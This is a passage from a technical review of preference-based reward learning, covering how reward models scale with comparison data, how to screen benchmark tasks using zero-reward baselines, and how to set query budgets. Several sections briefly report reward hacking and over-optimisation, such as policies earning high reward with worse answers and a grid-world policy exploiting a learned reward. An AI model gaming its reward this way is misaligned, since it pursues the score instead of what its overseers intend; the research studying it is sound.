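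The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. For the 0.6B reward model, it can't reliably distinguish √(log M) from log M, and log M fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. For the two larger models, √(log M) fits better when the labels contain no errors. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range. If both passed through the results at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they would differ between those points by at most about 4% of the total rise. Even at one billion comparisons, the log M curve would predict only about 16% more improvement since 600 than the √(log M) curve.

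The theory explains the shape of the curve better than its height. In the mathematical model, comparisons give no information about responses outside the data. The evaluation used only new prompts and new responses, so the theory, taken literally, would predict no gain. Real reward models do better because they learn general features of good answers. The parameter p represents this generalisation only loosely, and Aouad and colleagues do not measure it. A reward model that generalises well could also exceed the theoretical limit.

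The gold rewards weren't quite bell-shaped either. For all four prompts the researchers examined, the tail was longer for bad responses than for good ones, so exceptionally good responses may be rarer than the theory assumes.

Several features of the experiment also limit what it says about training language models with human labels:

- The gold reward model applies one consistent standard, whereas people disagree with each other. Even the noisy labels contain only random errors around that standard.
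- The researchers used the gold reward to find the best n for each reward model. A developer without access to the true reward might stop too early or over-optimise, and would then gain less.
- Nobody trained a policy. The researchers also tried giving sampled responses more weight the higher their learned reward, which imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning, and got nearly the same fits. But actual training may fall short of that ideal.
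- The smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest 1,000, so the curve combines the effect of more comparisons with that of more varied prompts. Adding comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

### Growth without end or a plateau?

The square-root-of-log law implies that performance never stops improving, so it can hold at every budget only if there is always a better response to find. Many prompts limit how good a response can be. For example, an answer to an arithmetic question can't be better than correct and clearly explained. Rewards on such prompts level off once the policy reliably reaches that limit.

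Performance can also level off because the reward model has little left to learn. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus noise, and the noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, as the usual sampling-error rates would suggest. If the noise variance equals the variance of the true reward at 10,000 comparisons, then for a fixed n, best-of-n sampling achieves 30% of the gain it would get from using the true reward with 1,000 comparisons, 71% with 10,000, 95% with 100,000 and 99.5% with a million. After that, only stronger optimisation, such as a larger n, would raise the reward much further.

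Aouad and colleagues' results don't show such rapid saturation, at least when each new batch of comparisons brings new prompts. But they can't rule out a distant ceiling, because none of the four fitted curves has one. The curve a − b/M^0.05 has a ceiling, yet between 600 and 300,000 comparisons it can stay so close to the square-root-of-log curve that the gap never exceeds 1% of the total rise. Its ceiling would be 3.7 times the improvement seen over that range. Telling these curves apart would require far more comparisons than anyone has collected.

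The distinction does not matter much for planning a labelling budget, because in both cases another tenfold increase in comparisons brings a modest gain. At a true plateau well below the achievable result, it would bring none. Uncertainty about which curve to extend also affects the thousandfold saving that Asghari and colleagues projected.

### More prompts are not more comparisons

Two studies that report little benefit from more data are mainly about training prompts. These are questions the policy answers during training, and the reward model scores the answers. Adding prompts requires no new comparisons and gives the reward model no new information about what people prefer.

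In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts. The learned reward rose steadily, but performance on most reasoning tests improved quickly at first and then barely at all. Having the policy write more answers to each prompt also had limited benefits. The average score on five tests was 50.7 before reinforcement learning. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, it rose to 53.5 with four answers per prompt and 53.6 with sixteen.

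The reward model, by contrast, kept improving with more data. In a mathematics experiment with up to 11,000 questions and 40 solutions per question, its best-of-n results improved almost linearly with the number of questions. For a training set of a given size, more questions worked better than more solutions to the same questions. The labels recorded whether each solution was correct, so this is only indirect evidence about comparisons, but it supports the concern that part of Aouad and colleagues' curve comes from greater variety.

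Hou and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improved performance much less than best-of-n sampling with the same reward model. A curve from best-of-n sampling may therefore overstate how much extra comparisons would improve a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance added five million prompts to an original set of one million, but performance did not improve (*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). It peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then fell. The reward model rated the policy's answers above the reference answers for about 90% of the new prompts, but when the researchers read the highly rated answers, many were worse than the references. The policy had learned patterns that earned a high reward without improving the answer.

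Keeping only the 10% of new prompts on which the policy had received the lowest rewards improved results, but raising that share to 20% or 50% made performance worse. The experiment varied the share of prompts kept, not the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, so it doesn't show that more preference data can be harmful.

The experiment is better understood as a case of over-optimisation. Test scores improved throughout training on tasks where programs could check the answers, for example by running code. Scores improved for about 2,800 steps when a reward model compared answers with a known correct solution. They began to fall after about 2,100 steps when the reward model had only a reference answer chosen by another reward model, or when an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model gave the reward. More prompts help as long as the reward remains trustworthy, and a better reward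 model, perhaps trained on more comparisons, could keep it trustworthy for longer.

### Datasets with millions of comparisons

The largest preference datasets contain tens of millions of pairs, most of which people did not label specifically for training. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the benefit of more data depended on the test.

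On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as well-written responses that miss the point, the loss fell as a power law for every model size. On questions with objectively correct answers, the 72B model improved steadily, while the 1.5B model did not improve on any test. On tests of subjective preference, no model size improved steadily with more data.

One reason may be that forum users and the test labellers have different preferences. Early in training, the reward models relied heavily on length, ranking 82% of pairs correctly when the preferred answer was longer but only 57% when it was shorter. With more training, accuracy improved when the preferred answer was shorter and stayed about the same when it was longer, so the models became less biased towards long answers. This improvement lowers scores on a test whose labellers like long answers. When the 72B reward model chose the best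 of 256 responses, performance peaked at 0.6 million pairs on Alpaca Eval, which tends to favour long answers, but continued to rise until 10 million on Arena Hard, where concise answers are explicitly requested.

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbot answers. The model's predictions of which chatbot people would prefer for a given prompt improved following a power law. This is some evidence that learning subjective preferences can scale when the training and test labels come from similar people, but the paper did not test whether policies improve in the same way.

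Wang and colleagues also trained on the forum pairs before training on three ordinary preference datasets. The table shows Arena Hard scores when a 7B reward model chose the best of 64 responses.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Without forum pairs | With forum pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 67.9 | 72.1 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 72.4 | 74.6 |

The score was 6.5 points higher with 800,000 comparisons than with 7,000, though the datasets also differ in quality and subject. Training first on the forum pairs produced about two-thirds of that gain with the smallest dataset. As with pre-training in robot tasks, easily collected data from other sources can replace many new comparisons, and it helps most when new comparisons are scarce.

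The quality of the labels can matter more than their number. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with 40 million pairs from public sources. In tests on an earlier version of this collection with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs left the reward model no better than one trained on a small, carefully chosen starting set. When people and language models checked the pairs first, the reward model kept improving as the dataset grew. An 8B reward model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs beat the previous best open one, which had 70B parameters.

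How people checked the pairs also made a large difference. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points. With written guidelines and tools such as search engines, they raised it by 3.2 points. These figures measure how well reward models rank responses, not how much better the trained policies would be. Still, when adding comparisons no longer helps much, a developer might gain more from giving annotators more time and better tools than from buying more quick judgements.

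Even careful labels can't reveal a preference if the responses never differ in the relevant way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 language models. For example, some users might want religious comfort after a loss, and others a secular reply. When a model wrote four responses to the same prompt, on average only 15% of the sets contained one that reflected traditional values. Standard training methods could not learn such preferences from datasets of such responses, even when the responses came from all 21 models.

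Asking one model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised this figure from 15% to 60%, and all the training methods tested then learned the preferences better. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to collect 233,319 human comparisons and released them as a public dataset.

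## Which tasks can tell a good learned reward from a bad one?

Comparing two methods on a task is informative only if a better learned reward leads to a clearly better policy. On some tasks the agent learns good behaviour from almost any reward, so the labels hardly matter. Other tasks are so easy that every method gets the top score with the fewest comparisons tested, or so hard that every method fails even with the most. In all these cases, a good method and a bad one produce nearly the same performance curve, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that they are equally query-efficient.

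### Training on a reward of zero

The simplest way to find out whether a task needs a reward is to train policies without one. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) did this in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using 17 datasets from D4RL, a widely used collection of recorded behaviour for offline learning. They trained policies on each dataset with the true rewards, with every reward set to zero, and with every reward set to the dataset's average. The zero and average rewards contain no information about which behaviour is better.

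Let T be the true return of the policy trained on the true reward. Let B and W be the best and worst returns among three alternatives: the zero reward, the constant reward and a policy that acts at random. Shin and colleagues then calculate

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max(T-B,\,0)}{T-W}\times 100\%$$

In a traffic-merging task, for example, the true reward led to a return of 160.3, and the alternatives led to returns between 85.2 and 117.0. The degradation is the true reward's lead over the best alternative (43.3) divided by its lead over the worst (75.1), or 58%. The table shows this and six other datasets, with returns averaged over three runs. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained agent.

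| Dataset | True reward | Constant | Zero | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87% |
| Medium-sized maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86% |
| Merging traffic, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 58% |
| Cheetah, random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20% |
| Cheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |
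| Hopper, expert | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 | 18.3 | 0% |

The degradation was below 5% on 10 of the 17 datasets, so a method that scores well on one of these may have learned nothing useful from its comparisons. The mazes are different because their recordings show a ball travelling to many random places, so copying the recordings does not take the ball to one particular goal.

Shin and colleagues set the threshold at 20% and kept five datasets: the two mazes, the traffic task, the random cheetah recordings and a robot arm in a kitchen. The threshold is a matter of judgement. An earlier version of the work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), set it at 25%, which would exclude the cheetah recordings and leave the kitchen task, at exactly 25%, on the borderline. The kitchen figures also need caution, because the paper gives a degradation of 16.7%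 for another kitchen dataset where the constant reward scored 0.5 and the true reward 0.3, which should make the degradation zero.

A low degradation can also mean that the training algorithm failed. On the cheetah task, the policy trained with the true reward scored 4,096 using medium recordings but only 468 using expert ones. The algorithm evidently used the expert data poorly whatever the reward, so the 0% degradation on that data is weak evidence about the task.

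### Query rules on the tasks that passed

On the datasets they kept, Shin and colleagues compared random pairs with pairs chosen by disagreement or by information gain. They estimated uncertainty with either an ensemble of reward models or dropout. Scores in the table are scaled so that the true-reward result is 100 and a random policy's result is 0. The last column, calculated from the first experiment, gives the better result from the zero and constant rewards on the same scale.

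| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 | 88 | 61 | 13 |
| Medium-sized maze | 72 | 86 | 71 | 53 | 44 | −11 |
| Cheetah, random | 96 | 114 | 101 | 84 | 92 | 80 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 | 86 | 84 | −73 |
| Kitchen | 80 | 105 | 159 | 49 | 65 | 75 |

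The mazes give the clearest evidence that the agent learned from the comparisons, since 10 to 15 comparisons raised performance far above the scores in the last column. The cheetah and kitchen tasks passed the test, but their scores with no reward information are close to their scores with the true reward. In the kitchen, both dropout rules did worse than a reward with no information.

Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement beat choosing them at random on four of the five tasks. Random choice won on the traffic task, although the paper's discussion reports a win for disagreement on all five. The lead is uncertain because each figure averages only three runs. When the researchers gave less weight to the highest and lowest runs, the lead on the medium-sized maze fell from 15 points to less than one.

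Without screening, high scores can be mistaken for evidence of a good learned reward. On the medium hopper recordings, one of the rejected datasets, the five rules scored between 89 and 94, but the constant reward would score 104 on the same scale. The rules' scores therefore don't show that they learned a good reward from few comparisons.

Shin and colleagues also built new tasks in which the recordings never show the whole desired behaviour. In one, they recorded 1,000 episodes of a cart moving at random with a pole attached, then used the recordings to train separate policies to balance the pole, spin it clockwise and spin it anticlockwise. The pole was balanced and in view for 23 of every 200 steps in the recordings, but for 111 under the learned policy. Anticlockwise spinning rose from 72 steps to 190, and clockwise from 71 to 128. Training for opposite goals on the same recordings is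 a strong test because an uninformative reward cannot lead to both.

### Why a wrong reward can work

Part of the explanation lies in how offline algorithms learn. Shin and colleagues used advantage-weighted regression, which trains the policy to copy recorded actions but gives each one a weight:

$$\text{weight} = \exp\left(\frac{R-V}{\beta}\right)$$

R is the total reward that followed the action in the recording, V is the average total from that situation, and β is a constant. If every reward is zero, R and V are both zero and every weight is 1, so the policy imitates the recordings, which can be enough to perform well when the recordings come from an expert.

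A constant positive reward can do better than imitation if some recordings end early. Suppose each step earns 1, and the hopper, a one-legged robot, falls after 100 steps in one recording and stays up for 900 in another. Actions that lead to the longer recording get more weight, so the policy learns to stay upright. This may be why the constant reward beat the zero reward by more than 200 points on the medium hopper data.

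In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, using either the true reward or one of three wrong ones: zero, random numbers, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On some hopper datasets, policies trained on wrong rewards did much better than imitation, and occasionally better than policies trained on the true reward.

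A small grid world shows how this happens. The agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings stop early when the agent touches lava, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they assign low value to anything the recordings don't cover. The algorithm in this example therefore treats stopping early as the worst possible outcome. With all three wrong rewards, it learns to avoid the lava and go to the key, whereas imitation copies the recorded mistakes and fails.

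Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the recorded behaviour a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem

$$\max_{\pi}\ \text{return of } \pi \text{ under the given reward, with } \pi \text{ staying within the recordings}$$

If every policy that meets this condition is good, the choice of reward hardly matters. The effect therefore also requires the recordings to have a helpful bias, such as longer episodes being better.

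The D4RL datasets differ in how well they separate good learned rewards from bad ones. In the medium hopper data, return is almost proportional to episode length, and wrong rewards often work well. Every cheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate return, and wrong rewards usually do no better than imitation. The "medium-replay" datasets, which contain everything an agent did while learning, are more varied. For the hopper and a two-legged walker, good results on these datasets generally require the true reward.

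For the hopper, this last finding conflicts with Shin and colleagues' test, where a constant reward slightly beat the true one on the medium-replay data. The difference probably comes from the algorithms. Even within Li and colleagues' experiments, one algorithm failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the walker, while two others often did well. Any screening test should therefore use the same algorithm as the comparison that follows.

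Li and colleagues also propose a score for the bias in a dataset:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^{*}}{\max\{J^{*} - J_{\text{worst}},\,0\}}$$

Here J* is an estimate of the best possible return, and J_worst is the lowest return from the three wrong rewards. If J* is 100, a J_worst of 90 gives a bias of 10, and a J_worst of 20 gives a bias of 1.25. A dataset with a low bias can still be unsuitable for testing learned rewards. If the zero reward earns 95 and the reversed one earns 0, the bias is 1, even though an agent can do almost perfectly with no reward. Shin and colleagues instead use the best result from an uninformative reward, which is the safer test.

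The survival instinct is specific to offline learning. An online agent can move away from good behaviour, so a wrong reward usually makes it behave badly. But an online agent can still learn to keep its balance from a constant reward if falling ends the episode.

### Robot-arm recordings that do need a reward

Robot-arm tasks have the same problem. Li and colleagues generated data for 15 Meta-World tasks from scripted expert policies, with random noise added to the actions most of the time. With wrong rewards, the two most pessimistic algorithms usually matched or beat imitation.

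Choi and colleagues had this problem in mind when they built the Meta-World datasets on which they tested LiRE. They aimed to stop recording when the agents succeeded about half the time, but they measured progress only every 50,000 steps, so the actual rates ranged from 32% for sweeping to 78% for pulling a lever. They then trained policies on the three wrong rewards to check that the policies failed.

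The table shows success rates in per cent with 500 labels. The second column gives the better of the zero-reward and random-reward results. The plain method is standard Bradley-Terry, and the column after it gives the range for five other existing methods.

| Task | No information | Plain method | Five others | LiRE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 26 | 98 | 19–100 | 99 | 100 |
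| Sweep | 0 | 80 | 10–94 | 78 | 98 |
| Pull lever | 1 | 51 | 10–96 | 96 | 98 |
| Turn dial | 16 | 50 | 27–69 | 79 | 75 |
| Sweep into hole | 25 | 25 | 21–32 | 49 | 79 |
| Press button from above | 13 | 10 | 4–35 | 67 | 88 |
| Close box | 1 | 10 | 0–13 | 52 | 93 |
| Press button behind wall | 2 | 0 | 0–9 | 79 | 56 |

All eight tasks pass the zero-reward test easily. If a random policy never succeeds, the degradation ranges from 69% for sweeping an object into the hole to over 99% for sweeping and for closing the box. But passing this test doesn't guarantee that a task can be used to rank methods.

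With 500 labels, opening the drawer is too easy to show which of the good methods is best. The plain method reaches 98%, so another method can beat it by at most two percentage points. The task can still identify poor methods, since two others reached only 19% and 36%. Using far fewer labels might separate the good ones.

Pressing the button behind the wall has the opposite problem. All six existing methods scored below 10%, and five scored below 2%. The task shows very clearly that LiRE can do something the others can't, but it can't be used to rank the others. On sweeping into the hole, a reward of zero achieves 25%, so success rates of 21 to 26% are not evidence of partial learning.

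The methods' scores differ most on the dial, lever and sweeping tasks, but the ranking changes from task to task. LiRE came first on the dial, tied for first on the lever and came fourth on sweeping, where OPRL, the method of Shin and colleagues, came first. Small gaps are also unreliable. On the dial, OPRL beat the plain method 54% to 50%, but with six runs each, the standard error of that difference is about six percentage points.

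Two methods can swap rank on the same task when the recordings change, so a result applies to a particular dataset and not necessarily to the task as a whole. On the original recordings for closing the box, LiRE beat DPPO, which learns a policy without a reward model, by 52% to 10%. On Choi and colleagues' mixed expert and random recordings, DPPO reached 41% with 500 labels, compared with 25% for LiRE.

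### Easy and hard test pairs

When researchers score the reward model instead of the policy, the difficulty of the task depends on which pairs are in the test set. Suppose a reward model misjudges 30% of close pairs and 2% of clear-cut ones. Its error is 16% on an even mixture, but only 4.8% if nine pairs in ten are clear-cut. If the target is an error below 10%, the model would need more labels to reach it on the even mixture, but would already meet it on the mostly clear-cut set.

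In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) measured how much this matters by simulating users of an assistive robot, such as a powered leg brace. In each query, the user tries a new setting and compares it with the previous one. The software learns how settings affect the user's body and which of eight outcomes, such as effort, the user cares about.

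The study divided its test pairs into four groups by the true difference in reward, from 0.02–0.04 up to 0.16 and above, and weighted each group equally. On this balanced test set, random queries needed 958 comparisons to reach 10% error, queries chosen by information gain needed 563, and queries chosen by the study's own rule needed 413. When the test set included only pairs whose rewards differed by at least 0.08, the study's rule needed about 50.

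Changing the test set therefore changed the number of queries needed by a factor of about eight, far more than changing the query rule did. At two minutes per query, the estimated time for the same method falls from nearly 14 hours to less than two. Near ties are again the cause, as in Zhao and Jun's example. A gap of 0.02 takes roughly 16 times as many comparisons to settle as a gap of 0.08. Park and Collins could not reliably estimate how many queries the smallest-gap group would need.

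The test set can also change which method looks better. Information gain beat random queries on the balanced set but did worse than them on the pairs with the largest gaps.

A hard test set is not necessarily a better one. After 1,000 queries, information gain and the new rule led to about equally good robot settings when the software could choose any setting, but the new rule did better when the researchers restricted the available settings in 210 different ways. Getting close pairs right may therefore matter more for a reward that has to work on several devices than for finding one good policy.

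### Screening tasks before a comparison

These results suggest a procedure that an experimenter can complete before testing a new method:

1. Fix the recordings or simulator, the clip length and the policy-training algorithm. A dataset that needs a reward with one algorithm may not need it with another.
2. Train policies on the true reward, a zero reward, a constant reward and random rewards. For offline tasks, add plain imitation. The best result without reward information is the floor, and the true-reward result is the reference line.
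3. Compare the distance between them with the variation between runs. If the standard deviation is 15 points and each method gets six runs, two methods must differ by about 17 points to be distinguishable. A task with only 20 points between floor and reference line can't rank several methods, even if it passes the 20% degradation test.
4. Run the plain method at the smallest and largest budgets planned. If it already matches the true reward at the smallest, the task is too easy for those budgets. If it stays at the floor at the largest, the task may reveal a breakthrough but will not rank ordinary methods.
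5. If reward-model accuracy is one of the results, fix the test pairs in advance and report accuracy separately for close and clear-cut pairs.
6. Choose the tasks before running the new method, and publish the results for the rejected ones. Otherwise, an experimenter could simply keep the tasks on which the new method wins.

Checking a task this way needs no human labels if the task has a true reward. If it doesn't, people can compare videos of the policy trained on the learned reward with videos of the imitation policy to see whether the learned reward led to any visible improvement.

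### Which tasks do recent papers use?

Papers from 2025 and 2026 use a mix of screened and unscreened tasks. Kang and Oh reused the LiRE recordings in 2025, so they compared methods on datasets where wrong rewards fail. Meta-World is also common in online experiments, where the main risk is that a task is too easy. For example, SENIOR reached 100% on closing a window with 250 comparisons, so a later method could not improve on that result with the same number of comparisons.

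Older D4RL datasets are also still in use. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses medium-expert and medium-replay recordings, including human labels for the hopper's medium-replay data. Findings about that dataset conflict, so the labels are informative only if the paper's own algorithm fails when trained with a zero reward.

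Yang and colleagues tested OPRIDE on several of the datasets that Shin and colleagues rejected. On medium cheetah data, OPRIDE and three other methods all scored between 41.5 and 42.4. On medium walker data, where wrong rewards often work, they scored between 70.6 and 72.7. One would expect differences this small if the reward hardly mattered, so the Meta-World results are better evidence for OPRIDE.

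Some researchers generate new recordings, as *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* does for three Meta-World tasks that involve pushing objects or placing them beyond a wall. The recordings come from scripted expert policies and vary in quality. Li and colleagues found that training with wrong rewards could perform as well as imitation learning on data from similar scripts, so new data of this kind needs its own zero-reward test.

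In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) include imitation in every comparison, which gives a useful baseline. Their method weights whole clips rather than single steps when training the policy. They tested it on ten Meta-World tasks and four walking or running tasks, using recordings from four policies of different quality.

With 50 comparisons, the seven preference-based methods had average success rates of 42% to 52% across the Meta-World tasks. Imitation, which ignores the preferences, averaged 46% and did better than three of them. On pulling a lever, it did better than all seven. With so few comparisons, success rates on these tasks barely show whether a method learned from preferences.

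With 500 comparisons, imitation rose to 57%, while the other methods ranged from 60% to 78%. Imitation probably improved because the larger budget also supplied more recordings, so its score has to be measured again at each budget. Opening a door now separated the methods well, with imitation at 52% and the others between 59% and 98%. Closing a window didn't separate them well because imitation alone reached 91%.

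Taranovic and colleagues also had ten people each answer 50 questions about the door-opening task. Imitation succeeded 74% of the time, and three of the seven preference-based methods did worse, at 55 to 64%. Without the imitation result, those scores could have looked like moderate success at learning what people wanted.

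## How should query budgets be set when methods are compared?

Even on a task that separates good learned rewards from bad ones, a test at a single budget can give a misleading winner. Suppose, as an invented example, that two methods reach these normalised returns after n comparisons:

$$A(n) = 0.9\,(1-e^{-n/100}), \qquad B(n) = 1-e^{-n/250}$$

Method A learns quickly but plateaus at 0.9. Method B learns more slowly and eventually matches training on the true reward.

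| Comparisons | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 250 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 2,000 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The performance curves for methods A and B cross near 570 comparisons. A researcher who tests the methods only at 250 comparisons will therefore recommend A, and one who tests them only at 1,000 will recommend B, although neither has made a measurement error.

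Real curves can cross too. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, studied a common way of building datasets for language models. A labeller picks the best of N responses, and the dataset records it as the winner of a pair with one of the others, so N = 2 is an ordinary comparison. On artificial data, a larger N gave more accurate reward models when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs onwards, N = 2 did as well or better, and at 131,072 pairs it led N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. A larger N makes the winner more clearly better than the other response, so the reward model learns the right order from fewer pairs. But the winners then all come from the top of the range, and the data contain few comparisons between middling responses.

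More often, one curve catches up with the other without crossing it. On Liang and colleagues' door-opening task, RUNE succeeded every time with either 2,000 or 4,000 comparisons, while PEBBLE did so only with 4,000. Testing only the larger budget would have hidden this difference.

### Which budgets and which summary figures?

It is safest to report the whole curve of performance against number of comparisons, with budgets that run from its steep part well into saturation. Doubling the budget each time covers a wide range with relatively few comparisons. Five budgets from 125 to 2,000 use 3,875 comparisons per run, less than twice the largest budget alone. If pairs are drawn at random from fixed recordings, smaller budgets can reuse part of the largest set, so people need to label only 2,000 comparisons. Online methods can't share labels this way because each method's policy produces different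 clips.

Readers also want a single number, but every summary hides something. One option is the number of comparisons needed to reach a stated score:

| Normalised return | A | B | Saving with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 81 | 173 | 2.1-fold |
| 0.80 | 220 | 402 | 1.8-fold |
| 0.89 | 450 | 552 | 1.2-fold |
| 0.95 | Never | 749 | None |

The number of comparisons a method saves depends on the performance threshold, so researchers should choose it before seeing the results. They should report runs that never reach the threshold as failures, because leaving them out of the average would make an unreliable method look efficient.

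The area under the curve, divided by the range of budgets, gives the average score across that range. It uses every point but depends on where the range ends. From 0 to 1,000 comparisons, A averages 0.81 and B 0.75, even though B scores higher at 1,000. From 0 to 2,000, B leads by 0.875 to 0.855. The spacing of the budgets also matters, because a simple average over the five doubling budgets gives the small ones more weight. That average puts A ahead, 0.83 to 0.77.

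The final level shows which method is best when labels are plentiful, but not how many labels that method needed. It is measured at the largest budget tested, where a method may still be improving. At 500 comparisons, A has almost stopped improving, but B will gain another 0.12 from the next 500.

The budget also determines how many runs are necessary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

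$$\text{runs} \approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where s is the standard deviation between runs. If s is 0.15 in the invented example, about 10 runs per method are enough at 250 comparisons and 53 at 1,000. At 500, where the curves are close together, it would take more than 400. An experimenter with ten runs per method could therefore detect A's early lead but would probably miss B's later one.

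### A study that set its budget to separate methods

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) considered this problem in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* when choosing how many comparisons to collect per round. Their method, PBRR, learns a correction to a hand-written reward that leads to bad behaviour. Each round, it records k episodes from the latest policy and k from a reference policy, which may be mediocre. A simulated teacher compares every episode in one group with every episode in the other, giving k² comparisons.

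The researchers set k to 19 for a traffic task and for a small grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes, 39 for giving insulin to a simulated patient, and 79 for setting pandemic restrictions. One round takes k² comparisons, which is 361, 1,521 or 6,241. They chose these values to reveal differences in efficiency while limiting the amount of policy training, since a new policy is trained after every round. After two rounds, PBRR was well ahead of all the other methods on every task except traffic, where it matched a standard method that learns the whole reward from comparisons.

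Large rounds reduce computation but make the measured saving in comparisons less precise. If one method passes a threshold after the first round of 361 comparisons and another after the second, the true saving could be anywhere from a few comparisons to several hundred. Pilot runs of existing methods are a sound basis for choosing a budget, but trying several budgets with the new method and keeping the one with the largest gap would exaggerate its advantage.

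More comparisons didn't always improve performance in this study. After about 1,800 comparisons in the grid world, the standard method had learned to reward standing on any tomato square, so its policy stayed at one tomato instead of watering them all. Its score fell and later recovered. When a score drops like this, the first budget that reaches a threshold makes the method look more efficient than it is, so the report should also give the budget after which the score stays above the threshold.

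### Reference lines

The plot should include the new method run on randomly chosen pairs, as well as the true-reward and zero-reward results. Otherwise, readers may credit the method's selection rule with gains that come from other changes. Katkuri and colleagues avoided that confusion by giving every method images drawn at random.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built two of their reference lines into the score itself:

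$$\text{scaled return} = \frac{\text{policy's return} - \text{reference policy's return}}{\text{true-reward return} - \text{reference policy's return}}$$

The reference policy scores 0 and the policy trained on the true reward scores 1. Unlike the simple ratio, this scaling also works when returns are negative. An experimenter could use the zero-reward policy as the zero point instead. The main plots cut off scores below −1, which makes them easier to read but hides how badly some policies failed, so the paper also gives the unscaled returns.

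### What to hold equal and what to count

Two methods with the same number of comparisons may differ in many other ways, most obviously in environment steps. If the whole performance curve comes from one run, the policy at 500 comparisons has usually trained for fewer steps than the policy at 1,000, so the curve mixes the effects of labels and training time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues largely avoid this by training a new policy for the same number of steps after each round. Other methods need a separate full-length run for each budget.

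The amount of policy training can also change the result. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer, the pandemic policy improved but the insulin policy eventually got worse. A fair comparison fixes the training length in advance or reports results at several lengths for every method.

The timing of labels matters too. Liang and colleagues created their smaller budgets by ending labelling earlier, so those runs also had no labels from late in training. In a separate test on a window-closing task, they spread the labels over training and cut each session from 50 comparisons to 10. PEBBLE's final success rate dropped sharply, while RUNE's did not. Keeping the schedule fixed and shrinking each batch is a cleaner way to test the effect of the number of labels.

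Reported budgets seldom include the labels used for tuning. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues searched up to 48 combinations of reward-model settings for each task, using an extra set of comparisons. Some of the episodes in that set came from a policy trained on the true reward, which a real user would not have. For several rival methods, they also used the true reward to choose how closely the policy should stay to the reference policy. This helped the rivals, so it doesn't explain PBRR's lead. Because of this tuning, however, none of the curves shows all the feedback needed to start on a new task.

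Tuning one method more than another can give it a lead by chance. Liang and colleagues tried three decay rates for the exploration bonuses and reported the best results, while plain PEBBLE has no such setting. If three settings are equally good, the standard deviation between runs is 20 percentage points, and each setting gets five runs, the highest of the three means will overstate true performance by about 7.6 points on average. Fresh runs with the chosen setting remove this bias.

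Skipped queries still take a labeller's time. In the procedure that Lee and colleagues published for B-Pref, each session makes a fixed number of requests, whether or not the teacher answers. If a teacher skips 30% of 1,000 requests, the reward model learns from 700 answers, but all 1,000 requests count toward the budget. A report should give the number of requests and the number of answers. It should also say whether labellers could declare a tie, since a question with three possible answers can provide up to 1.6 bits of information, compared with one bit for a question with two.

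A query budget should include labels from earlier tasks unless they were free. Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained on 1.5 million simulated comparisons and saved about 4,000 on opening a drawer, relative to the smaller budget that Liang and colleagues used for PEBBLE. If people had supplied the pre-training labels, the method would have needed about 375 such tasks to save as many labels as pre-training used.

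Labels from other models should be counted separately. A judge trained on human preferences draws on earlier human work, and each call to a commercial model costs money. When a method's own reward model labels extra pairs, the labeling uses only computation. A hand-written initial reward provides information even though it isn't a label, so a method that uses one should be compared with methods that also receive it.

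### Choosing from several options or ranking them

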